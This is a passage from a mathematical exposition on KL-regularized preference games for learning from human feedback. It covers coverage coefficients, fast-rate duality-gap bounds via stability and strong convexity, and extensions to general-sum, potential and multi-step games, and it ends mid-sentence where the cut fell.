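The numerator is the squared disagreement between two candidates on the pair of interest, and the denominator is their average squared disagreement on the data. When the two candidates are $\hat g$ and $g^\star$, the squared error of the estimate at $(x,a,b)$ is at most $D^2_{\mathcal G}$ times its average squared error on the data, and that average falls like $1/n$.

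All four coverage conditions have a $D^2$ version, in which one averages $D^2_{\mathcal G}$ over the pairs that the players would produce. Unilateral coverage, in the form that Zhang and colleagues assume, becomes

$$\sup_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,a\sim\pi,\,b\sim\pi^\star}\Big[D^2_{\mathcal G}\big((x,a,b);\mu\big)\Big]\;\le\;C_{\text{uni}} ,$$

together with the same bound when the other player deviates. For single-policy coverage both players use $\pi^\star$, for all-policy coverage both are free, and for reference-anchored coverage $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ replaces $\pi^\star$. The comparison between the equilibrium and the reference still holds, with the same factor $e^{2\eta}$, because changing the opponent's policy changes the weight of each pair by at most that much.

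Linear functions show what the class can contribute. Suppose every candidate has the form $g(x,a,b)=\theta^\top\phi(x,a,b)$, where $\phi$ is a vector of $d$ features and $\theta$ a vector of weights. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data, and assume that it is invertible. Then

$$D^2_{\mathcal G}\big((x,a,b);\mu\big)\;\le\;\phi(x,a,b)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\phi(x,a,b) .$$

A pair has a large value only if its features point in a direction that is rare in the data. The value doesn't depend on the number of possible texts, so the data can cover a text well even if no one has ever written it. However, the $D^2$ coefficient isn't always smaller than the density ratio. If the players produce exactly the same pairs as the behavior policy, the density ratio is 1, while the average of the right-hand side is $d$.

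The class matters a great deal in the running example with two responses, where the reference plays $a$ with probability $0.1$ and the equilibrium at $\eta=5$ plays it with probability $0.69$. If both responses in each comparison come from the reference, the worst pair is $(a,a)$, which makes up 1% of the data but comes up 69% of the time when a player who always plays $a$ meets the equilibrium policy. The density-ratio coefficient for unilateral coverage is therefore $0.69/0.01=69$.

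That pair is irrelevant to learning. By antisymmetry, a response has payoff zero against itself, and the learner knows this without data. Every candidate function is determined by one number, the payoff $v$ of $a$ against $b$. Two candidates with values $v$ and $v'$ differ by $(v-v')^2$, after squaring, whenever the two responses are different and agree whenever they are the same. Different responses make up 18% of the comparisons, so

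$$D^2_{\mathcal G}(a,b)=D^2_{\mathcal G}(b,a)=\frac{(v-v')^2}{0.18\,(v-v')^2}=\frac{1}{0.18}\approx5.6,\qquad D^2_{\mathcal G}(a,a)=D^2_{\mathcal G}(b,b)=0 .$$

A deviating player maximizes the average of $D^2_{\mathcal G}$ by choosing the response that most often differs from the opponent's. Against the equilibrium policy, that response is $b$, which differs from the opponent's 69% of the time. The coefficient is therefore $0.69/0.18$, or about $3.8$. The error bound is proportional to the coefficient, so using $3.8$ instead of $69$ reduces the number of comparisons the bound requires by a factor of 18.

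The same calculation at other penalty strengths gives the following coefficients, all with data from the reference.

| $\eta$ | Unilateral, density ratio | Reference-anchored, density ratio | Unilateral, $D^2$ | Reference-anchored, $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 10 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 27 | 10 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 5 | 69 | 10 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 10 | 98 | 10 | 5.4 | 5 |

The reference-anchored coefficient is smaller at all four values of $\eta$ when measured as a density ratio, but larger at three of them in the $D^2$ version. So anchoring to the reference does not always weaken the requirement, even in a game this simple. The exponential factor can also be very loose. At $\eta=5$, the two density-ratio coefficients differ by a factor of $6.9$, while the guaranteed limit is 22,026.

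Ye and colleagues use a variant of the $D^2$ coefficient that averages the disagreement over responses before squaring it. Disagreements of opposite sign can then cancel, so their coefficient is never larger than the $D^2$ coefficient for the same policies.

For a neural network, either coefficient is hard to determine. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related measure of uncertainty has no closed form for general networks, and they replace it with a heuristic in their experiments. The theory also assumes that the function class contains the true payoff. A small, rigid class keeps $D^2_{\mathcal G}$ low but may violate this assumption. A flexible class is more likely to satisfy it, but may also contain two functions that agree on nearly all the data and disagree completely about one rare text. For that text, $D^2_{\mathcal G}$ is again about one over its probability in the data.

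## How KL regularization makes the equilibrium error quadratic

Good coverage keeps the payoff error small on the response pairs that matter, but that error still shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. The learner then solves the estimated game and plays the resulting policy in the true one. Under a KL penalty, a payoff error of size $\epsilon$ leads to an equilibrium error of only about $\epsilon^2$, which gives the fast rate of order $1/n$.

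For example, suppose people barely prefer $a$ to $b$ in the two-response game, with payoff $v=1/\sqrt n$, and all $n$ comparisons are between $a$ and $b$. The standard error of the estimate $\hat v$ is then about as large as $v$, and $\hat v$ has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. Without a penalty, the learner always plays the response that looks better. When it picks the wrong one, each player could gain $v$ by switching, so the unregularized gap averages about $0.32/\sqrt n$. With a penalty, the policy changes smoothly with $\hat v$, so a wrong sign makes little difference, and the regularized gap averages at most about $\eta/(4n)$. For 10,000 comparisons and $\eta=5$, the unregularized figure is $0.0032$ and the regularized one is $0.000125$. These figures measure different gaps, but only the regularized gap shrinks at the faster $1/n$ rate.

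Zhang and colleagues prove that the fast rate holds in every KL-regularized zero-sum game when $\mathcal G$ contains the true payoff and the data satisfy unilateral coverage. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regularized duality gap of their plug-in estimator is of order $(\eta+\eta^3)\,C_{\text{uni}}\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)/n$.

The proof is easiest to follow when every candidate payoff is antisymmetric, as preferences are. Both players then use the same learned policy $\hat\pi$, just as both use $\pi^\star$ in the true game. For a fixed prompt $x$, let $g_\pi(a)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi}\,g(x,a,b)$ be the expected payoff of response $a$ against an opponent who plays $\pi$.

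### The loss from not playing a best response

Let $B$ be the best response to some opponent $\pi_2$. By the Gibbs form, $\log B(a)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)+\eta\,g_{\pi_2}(a)-\log Z$. Solving for the payoff and substituting it into the player's objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,g_{\pi_2}(a)-\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac1\eta\Big(\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|B)\Big).$$

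Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=B$. A player who uses $\pi$ instead of the best response therefore loses exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|B)/\eta$.

For small differences between two policies, the KL divergence grows with the square of the difference. If the best-response policy plays two responses equally often and a player uses probabilities $0.55$ and $0.45$, the divergence is about $0.005$. Doubling the deviation to $0.60$ and $0.40$ roughly quadruples it. Without a KL penalty, if one response is better than the others, the best-response policy always plays it, and a player's loss is only proportional to the probability the player puts on the other responses.

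Zhang and colleagues apply the identity twice. Suppose Player 2 uses $\hat\pi$, and let $\hat B$ be the best response to $\hat\pi$ under the true payoffs. Player 1 could then earn more than the equilibrium value by

$$J(g^\star,\dagger,\hat\pi)-J(g^\star,\pi^\star,\pi^\star)=\frac1\eta\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\hat B)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^\star)\Big).$$

$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\hat B)/\eta$ is the payoff Player 1 loses by playing $\pi^\star$ instead of $\hat B$ against $\hat\pi$, and $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^\star)/\eta$ is the payoff Player 2 loses by playing $\hat\pi$ instead of $\pi^\star$ against $\pi^\star$. By symmetry, the duality gap is twice the sum of these two losses.

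### From payoffs to policies

All the policies in that formula have the softmax form, so each is determined by its logits $z(a)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)+\eta\,\times$ (expected payoff of $a$). When the logits change a little, so does the policy. Let $P$ and $Q$ have logits $z$ and $z'$, let $w=z'-z$, and let $P_t$ be the softmax policy with logits $z+tw$, which moves from $P$ to $Q$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating the log-normalizer $\log\sum_a e^{z(a)+tw(a)}$ twice in $t$ gives the variance of $w(a)$ when $a$ is drawn from $P_t$. A Taylor expansion with integral remainder then yields

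$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\int_0^1(1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{P_t}(w)\,dt\;\le\;\frac12\max_a|z(a)-z'(a)|^2 .$$

The inequality holds because a variance is never more than the largest squared value, and $1-t$ integrates to one half.

Two quantities now control the logits. One is the distance between the policies, $\|\hat\pi-\pi^\star\|_1=\sum_a|\hat\pi(a)-\pi^\star(a)|$. The other is the payoff error on unilateral deviations,

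$$\mathcal E=\max_a\big|\hat g_{\pi^\star}(a)-g^\star_{\pi^\star}(a)\big| ,$$

which is the largest error in any response's expected payoff against the equilibrium policy.

The policies $\pi^\star$ and $\hat B$ are best responses under the same true payoffs to different opponents. Since payoffs lie in $[-1,1]$, their logits differ by at most $\eta\|\hat\pi-\pi^\star\|_1$. The policies $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^\star$ face different opponents under different payoffs, so the payoff error adds to the difference, which is at most $\eta(\|\hat\pi-\pi^\star\|_1+\mathcal E)$. Player 1's possible gain is therefore at most

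$$\frac\eta2\|\hat\pi-\pi^\star\|_1^2+\frac\eta2\big(\|\hat\pi-\pi^\star\|_1+\mathcal E\big)^2 .$$

This smoothness also depends on the penalty. As $\eta$ grows, the same small change in payoff moves the policy further, and without a penalty, a best response can jump from one response to another when their payoffs tie.

### Why the players' errors do not amplify each other

It remains to bound the distance between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^\star$, and the softmax bound is not enough for this. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\ge\frac12\|P-Q\|_1^2$, it only gives

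$$\|\hat\pi-\pi^\star\|_1\le\eta\big(\|\hat\pi-\pi^\star\|_1+\mathcal E\big),$$

which is no constraint at all when $\eta\ge1$. The difficulty is feedback. An error in one player's policy changes the other's best response, which in turn changes the first player's, and with a weak penalty this argument can't rule out that the errors grow.

Antisymmetry rules it out. Let $d=\hat\pi-\pi^\star$. Write the Gibbs form of both policies, subtract one from the other, multiply by $d(a)$ and sum over responses. The normalizing constants drop out because the entries of $d$ sum to zero, which leaves

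$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^\star)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\hat\pi)=\eta\sum_a d(a)\big[\hat g_{\hat\pi}(a)-g^\star_{\pi^\star}(a)\big].$$

The bracket is the sum of $\hat g_{\hat\pi}(a)-\hat g_{\pi^\star}(a)$, caused by the change in opponent, and $\hat g_{\pi^\star}(a)-g^\star_{\pi^\star}(a)$, the payoff error. The change in opponent contributes $\eta\sum_{a,b}d(a)\,\hat g(x,a,b)\,d(b)$. This is zero, because swapping $a$ and $b$ flips the sign of $\hat g$ and every term cancels with its mirror image. The payoff error contributes at most $\eta\|d\|_1\mathcal E$. By Pinsker's inequality, the left side is at least $\|d\|_1^2$, so

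$$\|\hat\pi-\pi^\star\|_1\le\eta\,\mathcal E .$$

This is the stability lemma, which holds for every $\eta$. Zhang and colleagues add up the errors of both players, so their version has $2\eta$. The only payoff error in the lemma is the one against $\pi^\star$, so the data need not cover $\hat\pi$, which is unknown when the data are collected.

This argument holds for any zero-sum game, even if the payoffs are not antisymmetric. The term for the change in opponent appears in both players' equations with opposite signs, so adding the equations cancels it. Zhang and colleagues express this by collecting both players' payoffs in one skew-symmetric matrix. Chen and Zhang point out that the fast rates for two-player zero-sum games rely on this structure, which non-zero-sum games lack.

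The cancellation still holds without the penalty, since it involves only payoffs. But the two KL divergences on the left disappear, because they came from the penalty's strong convexity, which makes the game strongly monotone. Without them, a small payoff error can change the equilibrium substantially. For example, when all responses tie, the slightest error in favor of one makes the learner always play it.

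### From policies back to the data

With the stability lemma, Player 1's possible gain is at most $(\eta+\frac32\eta^3)\,\mathcal E^2$. Zhang and colleagues, who round more loosely and allow any zero-sum game, get a coefficient of $2\eta+10\eta^3$ for each player. The cubic term comes from the opponent's change of policy, which is at most $\eta\mathcal E$. A policy change of size $s$ adds about $\eta s^2$ to the bound.

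The last step bounds the average of $\mathcal E^2$ over prompts using the mean squared error in the data. For each prompt, $\mathcal E$ is the largest error over responses. Always playing the response with that error is a unilateral deviation, so by the definition of coverage, the average of $\mathcal E^2$ is at most $C_{\text{uni}}$ times the mean squared error. With the constants that Zhang and colleagues give, least squares has a mean squared error below about $43\log(2|\mathcal G|/\delta)/n$. An unregularized learner can estimate the payoffs just as accurately, but the loss from using those estimates can be proportional to $\mathcal E$ instead of $\mathcal E^2$.

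### A shorter route through the reference policy

One can also bound the gap without comparing $\hat\pi$ with $\pi^\star$ at all. Start from the learned pair $(\hat\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)$ and let each player in turn switch to a best response under the true payoffs, written $\mathrm{BR}$. By the identity for the loss,

$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\hat\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi_1\|\mathrm{BR}(\hat\pi_2)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi_2\|\mathrm{BR}(\hat\pi_1)\big)\Big].$$

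This is exact. Moreover, $\hat\pi_1$ is already a best response to $\hat\pi_2$, only under the estimated payoffs. It faces the same opponent as $\mathrm{BR}(\hat\pi_2)$, so their logits differ only by $\eta$ times the payoff error

$$u(a)=\hat g_{\hat\pi_2}(a)-g^\star_{\hat\pi_2}(a).$$

No change of opponent enters, and there is no feedback to control.

The softmax policies between $\hat\pi_1$ and $\mathrm{BR}(\hat\pi_2)$ form a Gibbs path,

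$$P_t(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\exp\Big(\eta\big[(1-t)\,\hat g_{\hat\pi_2}(a)+t\,g^\star_{\hat\pi_2}(a)\big]\Big),\qquad 0\le t\le1 ,$$

and the variance formula gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi_1\|\mathrm{BR}(\hat\pi_2)\big)\le\frac{\eta^2}{2}\max_t\mathrm{Var}_{P_t}(u).$$

A variance is at most the mean square, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}_{P_t}(u)\le\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P_t,\,b\sim\hat\pi_2}\big[(\hat g-g^\star)^2\big].$$

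The payoffs on the path are weighted averages of numbers in $[-1,1]$, so they lie in $[-1,1]$ too. By the bound on the Gibbs form, neither $P_t$ nor $\hat\pi_2$ gives any response more than $e^{2\eta}$ times its reference probability. Replacing both policies by the reference therefore increases the average by a factor of at most $e^{4\eta}$. The same holds with the players' roles exchanged. Adding the two divergences and dividing by $\eta$ gives

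$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\hat\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)\;\le\;\eta\,e^{4\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;a,b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat g-g^\star)^2\big].$$

If both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the reference policy, the expectation on the right is exactly the error that least squares controls. The gap is then of order $\eta e^{4\eta}\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)/n$, with no coverage assumption beyond the data coming from the reference policy. If the responses come from another policy, the bound has another factor that measures how well the data cover pairs of reference responses.

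In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had already proved a result of this kind for preference games. Their learner fits the preferences by maximum likelihood and plays the equilibrium of the fitted game. They show that about $1/\epsilon$ comparisons suffice if the data cover pairs of reference responses. This result predates the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, who call theirs, to their knowledge, the first offline guarantee without pessimism for KL-regularized games. Zhang and colleagues add a polynomial dependence on $\eta$ under unilateral coverage.

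In the notation used here, Wu and colleagues get a factor of $e^{4\eta}+16\eta^2e^{16\eta}$, while the shorter derivation gives $e^{4\eta}$. At $\eta=1$, these are about 142 million and 55. Wu and colleagues evaluate $\hat\pi$ against its strongest opponent, which differs from the opponent the learner used to compute it, and the distance between these two opponents produces the larger exponential. Measuring the full duality gap avoids this mismatch, and any bound on it also bounds the one-sided gap they study, which is never larger.

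### The exponential factor and the coverage coefficient

At $\eta=62.5$, the value in the summarization experiments by Munos and colleagues, $\eta+\eta^3$ is about 244,000 and $\eta e^{4\eta}$ is about $10^{110}$. The bound of Zhang and colleagues has the much smaller factor, but it also contains $C_{\text{uni}}$, a density ratio that is extremely large when a language model supplies its own data. The reference route avoids $C_{\text{uni}}$ because rare texts stay rare under policies on the Gibbs path, so errors in their payoffs have little effect. With a strong penalty such as $\eta=1$, a factor of 55 is worth accepting to remove $C_{\text{uni}}$.

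With skew-symmetry, we can measure the payoff error against $\pi^\star$, so the proof doesn't need to convert $\hat\pi$ into the reference policy and no exponential appears. But this approach requires the data to cover arbitrary deviations from $\pi^\star$.

The requirement to cover *arbitrary* deviations is stronger than necessary. It comes from the maximum in $\mathcal E$, and a sharper inequality than Pinsker's removes it. For any two probabilities $p$ and $q$, $(p-q)\log(p/q)$ is at least $2(p-q)^2/(p+q)$. Using this in the stability argument, followed by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

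$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)\le(2\eta+\eta^3)\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;a\sim\frac12(\hat\pi+\pi^\star),\;b\sim\pi^\star}\big[(\hat g-g^\star)^2\big].$$

The only deviation left is from $\pi^\star$ to $\hat\pi$, and both policies are within a factor $e^{2\eta}$ of the reference. So a polynomial factor doesn't require the data to cover every possible response, but the data must still cover policies that are unknown at collection time.

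If we know only that the data come from the reference, any error bound for the plug-in estimator must include a factor exponential in $\eta$. Suppose there are two responses with $v=0.6$, and the reference plays the better response $a$ only $e^{-0.6\eta}$ times as often as $b$. The equilibrium plays both equally often, but only a fraction of about $2e^{-0.6\eta}$ of the comparisons are between $a$ and $b$. Once $n$ is large enough to include many such comparisons, the average gap is about $0.08\,\eta\,e^{0.6\eta}/n$, or $320/n$ at $\eta=10$ and $260{,}000/n$ at $\eta=20$. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential in their bounds is necessary. This example shows that some exponential growth is necessary for this estimator if the guarantee has to hold for every reference policy, although the gap here grows much more slowly than $e^{4\eta}$. The bound of Zhang and colleagues also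 grows exponentially in this example, because the $D^2$ version of its coverage coefficient $C_{\text{uni}}$ is about $e^{0.6\eta}/4$.

### Penalties other than KL

Both derivations use the softmax form of best responses, which is specific to the KL penalty, but the fast rate also holds for other penalties. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove a quadratic bound for any strongly convex penalty, including the $\chi^2$ divergence and several kinds of entropy. Their preference model describes each response by $d$ features and computes the probability that one response beats another using a skew-symmetric matrix that combines their features.

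For the payoff $g$, their argument takes a few lines. Let $X$ be the most that an opponent could gain against $\hat\pi$ in the true game, and let $\hat B$ be the policy that gains it. In the estimated game, no opponent gains anything against $\hat\pi$, so $X$ is at most the payoff error on the pair $(\hat B,\hat\pi)$. By antisymmetry, the error on the pair $(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)$ is zero. Subtracting it shows that

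$$X\le\|\hat B-\hat\pi\|_1\,\hat{\mathcal E},\qquad \hat{\mathcal E}=\max_a\big|\hat g_{\hat\pi}(a)-g^\star_{\hat\pi}(a)\big| .$$

By strong convexity, $\|\hat B-\hat\pi\|_1^2\le2\eta X$ when the penalty is KL or has the same convexity constant, so an opponent who moves far from $\hat\pi$ must gain a lot. Combining this with the first relation gives $X\le\hat{\mathcal E}\sqrt{2\eta X}$, and hence $X\le2\eta\,\hat{\mathcal E}^2$.

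Without strong convexity, only the trivial bound $\|\hat B-\hat\pi\|_1\le2$ remains, so the loss is at most $2\hat{\mathcal E}$, which is the slow rate. The plug-in estimator satisfies both this linear bound and the quadratic one. When the penalty is very weak, the linear bound is the smaller of the two, so the guarantee doesn't become meaningless as $\eta$ grows.

Lee and colleagues study online learning, where the learner keeps requesting new comparisons. Their learned policy competes against an exploration policy whose responses vary in every feature direction, so the data cover $\hat\pi$ by design. They find that the total loss over $T$ rounds grows only like $(\log T)^2$, which corresponds to a loss of about $1/t$ in round $t$, up to logarithms. An earlier online bound by Wu and colleagues needed no such exploration but grew exponentially in $\eta$. Lee and colleagues describe their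 result as a trade, since it requires exploration but replaces the exponential with a number, at least $d$, that measures how evenly the features vary.

Coverage of $\hat\pi$ is a problem for offline learning, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether their technique can be combined with that of Zhang and colleagues. In preference games with payoff $g$, the stability lemma resolves this problem because it implies that $\hat{\mathcal E}$ is at most $(1+2\eta)\,\mathcal E$. The regularized gap is then at most $4\eta(1+2\eta)^2\mathcal E^2$, which is still quadratic and involves only deviations from the equilibrium. The lemma's proof also works for any penalty with the same convexity constant.

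The fast rate comes from strong convexity together with the zero-sum structure. KL's specific contribution is the limit $e^{2\eta}$ on how far any policy can move from the reference. This limit allows a guarantee from reference data alone.

### The error in the two-response example

In the running example, where $v=0.6$ and the reference plays $a$ with probability $0.1$, the best response to every opponent is $\pi^\star$. The exact formula for the gap therefore reduces to $2\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^\star)/\eta$. The log-odds of the two policies differ by $\eta(\hat v-v)$. For small errors, the divergence is half the variance of the logit difference, or $\frac12\pi^\star(a)\pi^\star(b)\,\eta^2(\hat v-v)^2$, and therefore

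$$\mathrm{DualGap}\approx\eta\,\pi^\star(a)\,\pi^\star(b)\,(\hat v-v)^2 .$$

A single comparison of $a$ with $b$ has variance $1-0.6^2=0.64$. If both responses are sampled from the reference, 18% of the comparisons are between $a$ and $b$, so $(\hat v-v)^2$ averages about $0.64/(0.18n)$, or $3.6/n$. At $\eta=5$ the equilibrium plays $a$ with probability $0.69$, and the gap is about $5\times0.69\times0.31\times3.6/n$, or $3.8/n$. Reducing the gap to $0.01$ therefore takes about 380 comparisons.

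The general bounds are far larger. The unilateral coefficient at $\eta=5$ is also about $3.8$, by coincidence, so $(\eta+\eta^3)C_{\text{uni}}/n$ is about $500/n$. The table gives the same quantities at other penalty strengths. All entries omit the factor $1/n$, and the two bounds also omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| $\eta$ | Gap in the example | $(\eta+\eta^3)\,C_{\text{uni}}$ | $\eta\,e^{4\eta}$ |
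|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.2 | 55 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 41 | 5,960 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 500 | 2.4 billion |
| 10 | 0.76 | 5,500 | $2.4\times10^{18}$ |

At $\eta=1$, the constants affect which bound is smaller. With the constants from Zhang and colleagues, $2\eta+10\eta^3$ for each of the two players, the entry $9.2$ becomes about 111, and the reference route gives the smaller bound. At $\eta=2$ and above, the reference route's bound is much worse.

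Both bounds grow with $\eta$, but the gap peaks near $\eta=5$ and then falls. Because $v=0.6$ is far from a tie, the equilibrium almost always plays $a$ when the penalty is weak, and so does the learner unless its estimate is badly wrong.

The reference route is loose almost entirely because of its last step, which replaces the players' policies with the reference at the worst possible rate. Before that step, the bound is $\eta$ times the largest variance on the Gibbs path. As the data accumulate, the path shrinks to a point and this bound converges to the true gap.

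The factor $\eta^3$ in the bound of Zhang and colleagues accounts for the opponent's change of policy, which makes no difference when there are only two responses. Without it, the bound at $\eta=5$ would be $\eta\,C_{\text{uni}}/n$, or about $19/n$. Even in games where the opponent matters, the cubic term is a precaution for small samples. The payoff error against $\hat\pi$ differs from the error against $\pi^\star$ by the payoff error times the policy error, a product of two small quantities. In a fixed game with finitely many responses and data on every pair, the gap for large $n$ is therefore close to

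$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi^\star}\big(\hat g_{\pi^\star}(a)-g^\star_{\pi^\star}(a)\big)\Big],$$

which is at most $\eta$ times the mean squared payoff error on the equilibrium pair. In the long run, then, single-policy coverage sets the size of the error. Data on deviations are still needed to bring the learner near the equilibrium in the first place, and a weak penalty makes that phase longer, because the approximation holds only once payoff errors are small compared with $1/\eta$.

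## Several players, several steps and self-play

The proofs so far assume two players with opposite interests, each making a single decision. We can drop these assumptions one at a time to see which are necessary for the fast rate.

### More than two players

In a general-sum game, each of the $m$ players has its own payoff, and one player's gain need not be another's loss. Chen and Zhang let payoffs range from 0 to 1 and penalize each player's KL divergence from its own reference policy. Their method, GANE (General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium), fits every player's payoff by least squares and returns a regularized equilibrium of the fitted game. They measure error by the players' total possible gain from best-responding, which extends the regularized duality gap.

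To see why this error is quadratic, fix a prompt and one player $i$. Let $q(a)$ be the true expected payoff of response $a$ when everyone else plays the learned policies, and $\hat q(a)$ the estimated one. The most that player $i$ can earn, penalty included, is

$$F(q)=\frac1\eta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)} ,$$

and the derivative of $F$ with respect to $q(a)$ is the probability that the best response gives to $a$. The learned policy $\hat\pi_i$ is the best response to $\hat q$, so it earns $F(\hat q)$ in the fitted game. In the true game it earns $F(\hat q)+\sum_a\hat\pi_i(a)\,(q(a)-\hat q(a))$. The player's possible gain from switching is therefore

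$$F(q)-F(\hat q)-\sum_a\hat\pi_i(a)\,\big(q(a)-\hat q(a)\big)\;\le\;\frac\eta2\,\max_a|q(a)-\hat q(a)|^2 .$$

The left side is the distance between a smooth curve and its tangent, so it has no first-order term. A small payoff error changes the value of staying and the value of deviating by the same amount, so the two changes cancel.

This is the shorter argument from the previous section, applied to one player at a time. It never uses the zero-sum structure, but it does need the players to choose independently, because a player who deviates faces the same opponents as one who stays only if choices are independent. Chen and Zhang conclude that the fast rate comes from independence, not zero-sum symmetry.

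The zero-sum structure still matters for the constants, because the polynomial bound relied on the learned policy staying close to a unique equilibrium. A general-sum game may have several equilibria. Suppose two players each choose $a$ or $b$, both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and the reference is uniform. At $\eta=3$ this game has three regularized equilibria. In one, both players choose $a$ about 93% of the time, in another they choose $b$ that often, and in the third they choose each action half the time. A slight payoff error can lead the learner to a different equilibrium from the one the data cover. GANE's guarantee still holds because it only limits how much any player could gain by deviating from whichever equilibrium the learner reaches.

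Chen and Zhang therefore assume reference-anchored coverage, which leads to an exponential factor. The squared error in the bound is an average over the opponents' learned policies. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no policy in the fitted equilibrium gives a response more than $e^{\eta}$ times its reference probability. Replacing each of the $m-1$ opponents by its reference multiplies the average by at most $e^{\eta(m-1)}$. Chen and Zhang round this up to $e^{\eta m}$ and obtain a total error of order

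$$\frac{m\,\eta\,e^{\eta m}\,C_{\text{ref}}\,\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With ten players and $\eta=1$, the factor $e^{\eta m}$ is about 22,000.

### When the equilibrium is hard to compute

GANE assumes that a separate solver finds the equilibrium of the fitted game. In general-sum games this problem is PPAD-complete, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it and most theorists doubt that one exists. Chen and Zhang therefore offer a second method, GAMD (General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent), whose target is easier to compute. In each of $T$ rounds, every player moves to the best response to the average of the payoffs it has faced so far. GAMD then picks one of the $T$ rounds at random, and all players use their policies from that round, which correlates their choices.

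The target is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a policy of its own. GAMD's error has an optimization part of order $m\eta\log T/T$ and a statistical part of order

$$m\sqrt{\frac{e^{\eta m}\,C_{\text{ref}}\,\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

so about $\sqrt n$ rounds are enough to reach the slow rate, and more rounds don't improve it.

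The slow rate appears because correlation prevents the cancellation. Suppose a correlated policy has two players choose $(a,a)$ half the time and $(b,b)$ the other half, and the fitted payoff is too high by $\epsilon$ when the players match and correct otherwise. The learner then overestimates the value of staying by $\epsilon$. A player who deviates matches the opponent only half the time, whatever it plays, so the learner overestimates the value of deviating by only $\epsilon/2$. The true gain from deviating therefore exceeds the estimated gain by $\epsilon/2$, which is a first-order error.

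Chen and Zhang call this a fundamental structural barrier, but they don't prove a lower bound, and their own first result limits what lower bound is possible. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so GANE's output reaches the easier target at the fast rate. The slow rate is a tradeoff for tractable computation.

Even that difficulty seems avoidable when the penalty is strong. A player's expected payoffs change by at most half the total $\ell_1$ change in the opponents' policies, and the player's best response moves by at most $\eta$ times the change in payoffs. When $\eta(m-1)<2$, joint best responses bring any two sets of policies closer together, so the equilibrium is unique and repeated best-responding finds it quickly. This condition is equivalent to $e^{\eta(m-1)}<e^2\approx7.4$, so computation is hard only where the exponential factor already weakens the guarantee.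 The matching game above shows that the threshold is tight for two players, since its extra equilibria appear as soon as $\eta$ exceeds 2.

None of this restricts preference games, which have two players and zero sum, so that efficient algorithms for the equilibrium exist.

### Games with a common potential

Chen and Zhang also study $\alpha$-potential games. When one player changes its policy in such a game, the change in that player's regularized payoff differs from the change in a common function $\Phi$ by at most $\alpha$. The learner can then maximize $\Phi$ instead of searching for an equilibrium. Chen and Zhang report a $1/n$ rate for both ROPE, an idealized method, and OPMD, a decentralized method in which the players update separately. Replacing $m-1$ opponents by their references also introduces a factor of $e^{\eta(m-1)}$ here.

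OPMD achieves the rate only up to a bias that comes from $\alpha$. At a maximum of $\Phi$, no policy change raises $\Phi$, but each player can still gain up to $\alpha$ by changing policy, and the gains of all $m$ players can total up to $m\alpha$. More data can't reduce this bias, because it comes from the mismatch between $\Phi$ and the players' payoffs.

Every finite game is an $\alpha$-potential game for some $\alpha$, but for cyclic preferences that $\alpha$ is too large to be useful. In the three-person example from the first section, each winning response has payoff $1/3$. If the two players take turns switching to the response that beats the other's, each switch gains $2/3$, and after six switches both players are back where they started. The KL penalties cancel over this loop because each player returns to its original response. The players' gains therefore add up to 4, while the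 changes in $\Phi$ add up to zero. On at least one switch, the gain and the change in $\Phi$ must differ by $2/3$ or more, so $\alpha\ge2/3$. Without the penalty, no player can gain more than $2/3$ by switching in this game, so the guarantee is vacuous. With only two responses, the gain from switching does not depend on the opponent's response, and $\alpha$ is zero.

### Several steps

A conversation has several turns, and an early response affects what comes later. In a zero-sum Markov game, at each of $H$ steps, both players see the current state, choose an action, and receive a payoff between $-1$ and $1$. The next state depends on both actions and on chance, and every step has its own KL penalties.

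ROSE (Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium) extends the plug-in estimator to this setting by working backward from the last step, without any pessimistic correction. At the last step, it fits the payoff by least squares and solves a one-step regularized game in each state. The value of that game, including penalties, is the estimated value of reaching the state. One step earlier, it fits the observed payoff plus the estimated value of the next state, and again solves a one-step regularized game with the fitted function. It repeats this until it reaches the first step.

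The published theorem for ROSE bounds the regularized duality gap, up to logarithmic factors, by

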